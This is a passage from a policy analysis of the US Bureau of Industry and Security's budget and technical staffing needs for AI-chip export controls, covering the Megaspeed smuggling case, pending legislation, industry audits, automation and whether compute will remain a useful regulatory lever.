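The previous year's request was less successful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $303 million and 830 posts, including 19 new ones for engineers. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved only $211 million, $20 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress eventually provided $235 million, about 39% of the increase BIS had wanted, and BIS then doubled the number of engineers it asked for.

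Both chambers have proposed more generous funding this time. The House bill gives BIS the full $450 million requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, provides $414.2 million, or 83% of the requested increase. The draft gives BIS a single sum for its operations, with none reserved for engineers, so the bureau could hire fewer of them and more agents.

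Neither bill is law. As of 24 November, the Senate had passed none of the twelve annual spending bills, and a temporary measure was keeping most agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)). The White House budget office has since prepared for another temporary measure lasting until 31 March 2027 (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). BIS would then spend half the fiscal year without the money for its new posts. If Congress provided the money on 1 April and hiring took the usual 100 days, the first engineers would start in July. The Senate draft would soften the effect of this delay by letting BIS keep $94 million until it is spent, instead of losing the remainder at the end of September.

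Democrats will control Congress from January, but that needn't hurt BIS. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among the senators who objected when the White House held back emergency funds in 2025. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* covered that dispute on 2 April 2025. The article concerns $20 million of that year's money, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, and not the 2027 request. The dispute shows that an agency can't always spend what Congress gives it.

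The 80,000 Hours forecast covered NIST as well as BIS, and the President wants to shrink NIST. His budget would cut the agency's funding from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to a Congressional Research Service table. The account that pays for its scientific and technical research would fall by 42%. NIST houses CAISI and employs people who measure semiconductors, so the government could lose more hardware expertise from cuts on that scale than the 38 posts at BIS would add. House Democrats say the House bill also cuts NIST, though Congress hasn't settled the amount.

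### More chips and more smuggling

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. BIS's annual budget stayed at about $191 million over the same period. Revenue grew faster than the number of chips sold, since newer chips cost more, but the number of chips that could be diverted has still risen much faster than the number of people looking for them.

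The workload hasn't necessarily grown eightfold, because many of the chips stay in the United States and an inspector doesn't have to examine more of them at a large site than at a small one. Work grows mainly with the number of sites, buyers and resellers. The November rule adds more work by requiring licences for advanced chips going to five more countries and by giving BIS an interest in who rents computing as well as who buys it.

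Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reportedly estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips to China over 2024 and 2025. Any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how much of the trade investigators and journalists have uncovered. Researchers also often count in "H100-equivalents", under which one B200 counts as more than two chips. If the estimate uses that unit, there are fewer physical chips to find than the range suggests.

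Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many investigators BIS needs. The company that C4ADS traced had imports worth $4.6 billion, which at $30,000 a chip would be about 150,000 chips, more than half of the low estimate. A few networks of that size could account for most of the smuggling, and one successful case against such a network might stop more smuggling than hundreds of small cases. But it may involve shell companies in several countries and take years.

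### Too many leads

In its 2026 submission, BIS said that its agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, or about 3,900 cases and 2,850 leads across 150 agents. Kessler testified in July that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. He was requesting funding when he said this, but the caseload figures support his claim. Spreading the same work over 490 agents would leave each with about eight cases and six leads, although part of the new analysts' job would be to find more cases and leads.

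Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* summarises the bureau's report for fiscal year 2025. BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. Indictments and arrests rose from 112 in calendar year 2024 to 162 in 2025. Held shipments and prosecutions both give engineers licence determinations to make, though none of these figures is specific to AI chips.

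BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 135 for each of the dozen officers. At that pace, 65 officers would make nearly 8,800 checks a year, and engineers in Washington would have many more photographs, serial numbers and power readings to interpret. Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS granted a licence, which is one for every 700 applications at the 2023 rate.

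Penalties have risen even more sharply, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but they are a poor measure of workload. BIS's 53 administrative actions in fiscal year 2025 brought in $108 million, and $95 million of that came from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000. In the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties, and a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials seems to account for nearly all of that.

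The Applied Materials case concerned equipment for making semiconductors, and the Cadence case concerned design software and hardware, so neither of those large cases was about AI chips. Both needed people who understood chip design and manufacturing, but not someone who could inspect a data centre. Kessler pointed to a case that did involve AI servers, an indictment of three people accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of them through Southeast Asia.

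Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that enforcement agents pay for themselves, bringing in three to ten times their cost in penalties each year. Penalties came to about $2.2 million per agent in 2025, four times the requested cost of a new agent, but only about $107,000 in 2024. Congress can't count on the money because the total depends so heavily on one or two settlements. Fines also generally go to the Treasury rather than to BIS, so a record year doesn't give the bureau more money for hiring.

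Ordinary licensing gets much less attention in the request. The Heritage Foundation says applications took about 43 days each to review in fiscal year 2023, and according to the Mondaq commentary that gives the $151.9 million figure, the request includes nothing about clearing the backlog. The 38 engineers would work on the licensing side of the bureau but would support investigations, so they might not help a company waiting for permission to ship servers to Malaysia.

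### Bills that would add work

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators have agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act in the final defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act. The package is not yet law. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. This year's bills have made it past the stage at which an administration usually presses for changes.

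AI OVERWATCH would give Congress a say over the most sensitive licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 2 in January. As introduced, the bill would make Commerce notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to countries such as China, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution. The President could veto it, so stopping a sale he favoured would normally take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

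Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). By late November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and certain other countries outright. Under the notification system, BIS engineers would have to explain to legislators what each shipment would let the buyer do, and congressional committees would want an adviser who could check the explanation. A ban would leave fewer licences to review, but Chinese buyers who still wanted the chips would have to smuggle them or rent them abroad, which would create more work for investigators and the engineers who support them. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions to the bill that address Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres.

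The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, where the Dutch company ASML expects to make about 20% of its sales this year. Administration officials have given legislators technical feedback on it. Deciding which machines matter takes experience of semiconductor manufacturing, because a machine's specification doesn't fully determine what a factory can make with it. For example, a factory can expose the same layer of a chip several times to print finer features than the machine could produce in one pass. BIS would have to judge whether equipment sold for ordinary chips could also make AI processors, and persuade Dutch and Japanese engineers who may disagree.

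The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but isn't one of the three measures negotiators approved for the defence bill. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment when the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Kasanmascheff notes that this could cover the rental of computing power, which would settle much of WilmerHale's doubt about BIS's authority over renting. A test based on risk is harder to apply than one based on TPP, because BIS would need to know what a customer was doing with the chips. It might therefore need engineers who can tell training from other work. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, although the White House's additions to AI OVERWATCH may partly overlap with it.

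Another Senate bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, would reform licensing and set up technical advisory committees (Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Such committees can bring in current knowledge from industry for a few days a year, but they create few jobs, and their members may work for the companies the rules affect.

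### Every driver, and whether anyone has paid for it

The table is current as of early December 2026. Most of the laws and rules create technical work without setting aside money for specialists. Only the BIS request includes a sum specifically for engineers, and Congress hasn't approved it.

| Driver | Status | Task it creates | Specialist needed | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export licensing, including the H200 terms | In force | Classify chips and assess what buyers could do with them | Chip architects | Nothing extra for ordinary licensing in the 2027 request |
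| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force | Add up capacity and judge whether sites are linked | Data-centre and network engineers | None in the rule |
| EU compute threshold | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Check developers' compute figures | Cluster and machine-learning engineers | The AI Office's general budget |
| State AI laws | California's in force; New York's takes effect in January 2027; Illinois's enacted | Apply compute thresholds and audit developers | Compute-measurement specialists | In Illinois, developers pay the auditors |
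| BIS budget request for 2027 | Pending | Make licence determinations and give evidence in court | Engineers in several fields, including chips | $11.7 million for 38 posts, if Congress agrees |
| Chip Security Act | Pending in the defence bill | Check where exported chips are | Firmware, network and hardware-security engineers | Estimated cost of $12 million through 2031, not yet funded |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Pending in the defence bill | Justify licences to Congress or enforce a ban | Chip architects, investigators | No separate sum identified |
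| MATCH Act | Pending in the defence bill | Decide which chipmaking machines to control | Semiconductor manufacturing engineers | No separate sum identified |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Assess how customers abroad use rented chips | Cloud and cluster engineers | No separate sum identified |
| BIS licensing reform bill | Proposed | Advise on technical questions in licensing | Industry engineers, part-time | No separate sum identified |
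| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced, with no start date | Test whether the location reports are true | Software and hardware-security engineers | Nvidia provides the tool; nothing for independent tests |
| US–China dialogue | Talks, with no limits to verify | Assess AI incidents, and perhaps later design verification | Software and network-security specialists first | None announced |

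## What could keep the demand from growing?

Most of the drivers in that table depend on a regulator acting on the evidence its staff find. Some critics of BIS think it fails to do this. In *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told CBS News that "the real scandal" was the lack of enforcement. If he is right, more engineers would mostly have produced more findings that BIS didn't act on.

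### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the account of the case that the Commerce and Justice Departments gave in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran it. The Justice Department later took the lead. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, but said 17 defendants in six investigations faced charges of smuggling semiconductors.

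That sequence is fairly normal for a criminal case, but other accounts add to it. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler, the head of BIS. Over the next few weeks, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times. Kessler also directed Teter to the enforcement officials, who told him that sharing information about an open investigation would be "highly unusual", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce handed the case to Justice after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

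Megaspeed may not have been the only case affected. Four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had almost stopped in 2025. One put the number at "50 or 60". Multiple sources said investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false".

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia evade the controls. Commerce replied that penalties had risen sharply and that authorities had charged more than 300 people and five corporations, according to International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026). This doesn't really answer the allegation, because the largest penalties concerned chip-design software and chipmaking equipment, and the 300 people faced charges over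 export controls in general. BIS could have been enforcing other controls while its Nvidia cases stalled.

### The gap in the Entity List

CBS's sources are anonymous, but readers can check one of their claims against public records. The sources said Commerce had gone 18 months without adding a company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, before it listed Megaspeed, and that this was the longest gap in over a decade. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover.

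The Federal Register, the government's official journal, contradicts them. BIS added 32 entities in September 2025, in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), and 26 more on 9 October, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The next addition came about thirteen and a half months later, on 23 November 2026, when BIS filed the rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. CBS itself had reported ten days earlier that the last addition was in October 2025.

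BIS added 142 entities in fiscal year 2025, or about 12 a month, according to Mondaq, so a pause of more than a year still needs explaining. A shortage of engineers is an unlikely cause, because the committee of several departments that decides on additions mostly considers who a company is and what it has done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four other departments and offices had supported listing Megaspeed but that "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The pause began in the same month that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, so the administration may have been avoiding a quarrel with China rather than protecting Nvidia.

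Lawyers now disagree about how much the listing covers. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, McGuire pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending the ban to foreign-made items containing US technology. But BIS says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made.

### What more engineers would have changed

More engineers would probably have changed very little in the Megaspeed case after the autumn of 2025, because BIS had already identified the company, requested the records and visited the site.

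Engineers might have made a difference earlier. Teter told the House committee that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many chips inspectors had tried to find. If they could not find 50 of 100 chips picked at random, half the fleet might be gone, but repairs could explain 50 missing from a count of 100,000. A hardware specialist would have asked for the total and the repair records. A finding that includes both is harder for a superior to dismiss, and it stays in the file for anyone who reviews the case later. Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips on 20 November, RedState reports.

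Sending cases to the FBI doesn't remove the need for BIS's specialists either. Prosecutors still have to show that the goods required a licence, so the 33 people who make licence determinations would still have to work on the cases. A former official told CBS that the investigation of the server maker Super Micro began in export enforcement. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. He denies the charge.

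If agents were kept from finishing 60 cases, as alleged, BIS's average of 26 open cases per agent would overstate their workload only slightly, because 60 is about 1.5% of the roughly 3,900 open cases. The stalled cases could still be a large share of those about AI chips.

Licensing had similar trouble. In August 2025, sources blamed turmoil at BIS for thousands of stalled applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Besides the loss of experts, they said BIS's leaders micromanaged staff and told them to limit their contact with companies. The Commerce Department said it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions. An engineer who can't easily ask a manufacturer about a chip's operating modes will take longer to review each application, so hiring a second engineer would only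 partly help.

BIS's biggest rule of 2026 was the November rule on remote access, but the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to MeriTalk. Some of the demand for technical advice may therefore come from departments that the forecast doesn't mention.

Political will can also return faster than an agency can hire. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised investigations, while an engineer hired today might need a year to become a useful witness. The current leadership has asked for 38 more technical staff, which suggests that it doesn't simply want to know less, although it could still choose which cases the new staff work on.

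### Chip makers, cloud companies and auditors

Private companies and journalists can already do some of the tracing without a regulator. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai held a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Bloomberg had identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced the equipment to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte also said no US official had contacted it.

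BIS's November rule moves more of the work to companies. According to National Law Review, exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool will report where some customers' chips are. Illinois requires AI developers to have an annual independent audit, and California requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for external auditors.

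If governments continue in this direction, most new hardware jobs could be at Nvidia, server makers, cloud companies and audit firms. The forecast of many new *regulatory* roles would then be wrong even if technical work grew quickly.

Still, companies' own checks have gaps. Gigabyte had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. The departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he ordered the block in October. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers who distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block, so they could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders in good faith. A regulator with both Nvidia's records and the server makers' could have noticed any such orders.

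An audit can have the same weakness if the audited company controls it. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips and verify its compliance, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Even a conscientious audit will be of little use to BIS unless BIS knows which sites the auditors saw, who chose them and where the list of serial numbers came from. In the same article, Malaysia's trade ministry clarified that its routine visits to data centres used by a Megaspeed affiliate did not mean it had cleared the company.

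The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating technical checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the plane's certification work. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about the plane's new flight-control software to assess it independently.

To avoid this, a regulator would need to choose the samples, keep its own list of what should be at each site and repeat some of the audits. Suppose auditors file 100 reports a year and five are false. If the regulator repeats ten at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one false report. Over three years the chance is about 80%. If each repeat takes two engineers two weeks, ten take 40 weeks of work, roughly one full-time job. The regulator would need more than one person, because somebody who can check a compute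 estimate may be unable to test firmware. But half a dozen specialists could supervise a fairly large audit industry.

Hardware specialists would also help when the regulator asks industry for advice. According to the House committee, Kessler sent Nvidia the draft security conditions for selling H200s to China in early 2026. Teter then collected edits from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several government agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that it isn't clear whether Commerce accepted any of the changes. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but if a company says a condition is technically impossible, an agency with no engineers of its own has to take its word for it or guess.

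### Could AI systems do the work?

BIS wants to go from 33 technical specialists to 71. Software that slightly more than doubled each specialist's output would have the same effect, without the hiring problems of pay, citizenship and security clearance. Many of the tasks look suitable for automation because they consist of reading documents and comparing numbers, and AI agents can now do long programming tasks with little supervision.

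| Task | What software could do | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a chip | Find the exact model and recalculate its TPP | Settle a disputed reading of the rule |
| Tracing goods | Match serial numbers and company records across languages | Obtain records that a company hasn't handed over |
| Estimating compute | Repeat the calculation and look for inconsistent logs | Watch a test run and confirm where the logs came from |
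| Reviewing firmware | Search the code for flaws and unexplained changes | Extract the firmware from a suspect chip |
| Giving evidence | Prepare calculations and charts | Testify and answer the defence's questions |

There is little public evidence on how well AI systems do these jobs. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from detectors that use chip readings to tell training from other work. Their average accuracy was high, but one of them was wrong more than half the time on the hardest family of disguises. Regulators should expect a similar pattern elsewhere, with good results on ordinary cases and much worse results when somebody is trying to deceive the system. Even a 1% error rate on the nearly 38,000 licence applications that BIS received in 2023 would mean about 380 mistakes, and smugglers would learn which product descriptions get through.

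Records can also be wrong about the physical world. Shipping data showed that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. When Indonesian police searched its premises at the FBI's request, they found no AI chips and server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, a senior official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The company also rents space at an industrial estate 45 km away, so one empty site doesn't prove that the chips left the country. But a program that read only the import records would have listed the hardware as being in Indonesia, and the police could see that the racks were empty without any engineering training. An engineer would have been more useful if the racks had been filled with cheaper cards in place of the imported ones.

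Courts also limit how far AI could replace specialists. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant may question the analyst behind a forensic report. An AI system's output might reach a jury without an analyst's report, but a draft rule of evidence released for public comment in 2025 would hold such output to the reliability standard for expert testimony. Somebody would still have to explain how the system works and how often it is wrong.

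Automation could even increase the need for people in the field. Kessler says BIS's investigators already have more leads than they can handle. A system that read every customs form would probably find many more, and each good one would require a visit, a warrant or an interview. Smugglers can use AI too. Falsifying five sets of records so that they agree once took several careful people, but software could make it much easier. Regulators would then have to rely more on what they can measure themselves.

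So BIS might need fewer people to read data sheets but about the same number to visit sites, test hardware and testify. Young engineers also learn the job by reading data sheets, so with fewer of those positions BIS would have to find another way to train witnesses.

### Compute could become a weaker lever

All these jobs depend on compute remaining worth regulating. Wiblin and Harris suggested in the 2023 interview with Heim that algorithms might improve until a home computer could do what once took a supercomputer. They thought regulators might have only "a decade or two" before tracking every dangerous collection of chips became impractical and invasive.

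Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 180. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would then take about 5.5 × 10²², which 54 H100s in seven servers could do in a month. No inspectorate could keep track of every group of seven servers in the world.

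Heim replied that the compute used by the largest projects was growing faster than the requirement was falling. It was doubling about every six months, which would multiply it by about 1,000 over five years. The most capable models would still come from a few enormous sites, and defenders would usually have better systems than amateurs. Heim thought controls could provide extra time, but only a limited amount.

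The disagreement is partly about which models are dangerous. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the fall in the computing power required matters most, and hardware controls will eventually stop working. If the concern is who has the most powerful AI, the largest clusters will matter for longer. In the first case, demand for specialists could rise before it falls, because a lower threshold means many more sites to check, until there are too many to check them all.

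#### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also avoid having one conspicuous site by splitting the training between cities. Suppose groups of chips in different cities train a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and each training step takes ten seconds. If the groups exchange all the parameters after every step, each must send 160 gigabits a second. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets the groups work separately for about 500 steps before combining their results. That reduces the average to 0.32 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry.

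Early public examples were small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/170 of the EU threshold. Distributed training runs like this have grown since, but the largest ordinary training runs have grown too.

If a developer trained a model across sites that needed to exchange very little data, the training would be harder to find with satellite images or to block by limiting network speed. The November rule's test of "linked" data centres would also be harder to apply. But the developer would need at least as many chips as before, so regulators could put more effort into chip registries and sales records than into inspecting large sites. That would shift the work from data-centre engineers to investigators.

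#### More compute at the time of use

Many recent models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a 100-billion-parameter model generates 100,000 tokens to solve a hard problem, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A service that solved a million such problems a day would use 10²⁵ FLOP every 500 days. That is as much as a training run at the EU threshold, but none of it counts toward the threshold under the Act.

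Training thresholds are therefore a weaker guide to what a model can do than they used to be. But a developer needs chips for as long as people use the model, so export controls and limits on rented computing may have more effect. If so, fewer specialists would work on training totals and more would work on who is using which chips.

#### Chinese chips

Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China have grown sharply, reaching 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Analysts estimate that its Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If all the chips shipped were 910Cs, their combined arithmetic speed would match that of roughly 460,000 H100s. The true figure is lower if some were older models. American licensing rules don't restrict how Huawei sells these chips in China.

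Chinese buyers still go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia's products, even though export controls seem to be losing their leverage. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the US blacklist. This suggests that Huawei's chips are worse, in short supply, or both. As Huawei's output grows, regulators would have fewer reasons to inspect Malaysian data centres for diverted Nvidia chips and more reasons to control chipmaking equipment. They would need more people who have worked in a chip factory, and would need them even more under a treaty, to estimate how many chips China makes.

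### Should governments have this power?

Some people would rather the demand went unmet, mainly because they worry that whoever controls the chips can decide who gets to build advanced AI. In the same interview, Heim discussed an international "compute bank" that would manage access to data centres, and said he might want data centres to have a big red off switch. A government could use such a switch against a terrorist, a competitor of a favoured company or a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues, who made the standard case for regulating compute, also warned that it could concentrate power and reduce privacy.

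Privacy matters commercially as well. Heim pointed out that Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor, because it trusts that Amazon can't see what it does with them. A provider normally knows only how many chips a customer used and for how long. Rules requiring providers to know much more would undermine that trust, and companies might buy their own machines instead, where a regulator would see even less.

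Controls can also damage relations with other countries. Malaysia's trade ministry told The Business Times that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. The November rule made Malaysia one of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. The Malaysian government may cooperate less readily with American inspectors if it thinks the rules are meant to hold back its data-centre industry. China also has more reason to fund its own chip-making each time Washington tightens the controls.

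These objections are stronger against new powers than against hiring staff to apply existing ones. If BIS were short of engineers, the November rule would still be in force, but officials would apply it crudely, for example by treating all of a cloud company's sites as linked because nobody could examine the network. Much of the burden would fall on honest companies. Engineers can also make checks less intrusive by replacing a tool that sends detailed performance data with one that reports only a signed response and a delay.

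Technical skill can make a regulatory power more tempting to use. A government can't require chips that stop working without a government licence until engineers have designed them well enough to resist tampering, and once it has paid for the design, it will be under some pressure to use it. Someone who opposes such chips could reasonably support hiring hardware specialists to inspect data centres but oppose hiring them to develop remote controls.
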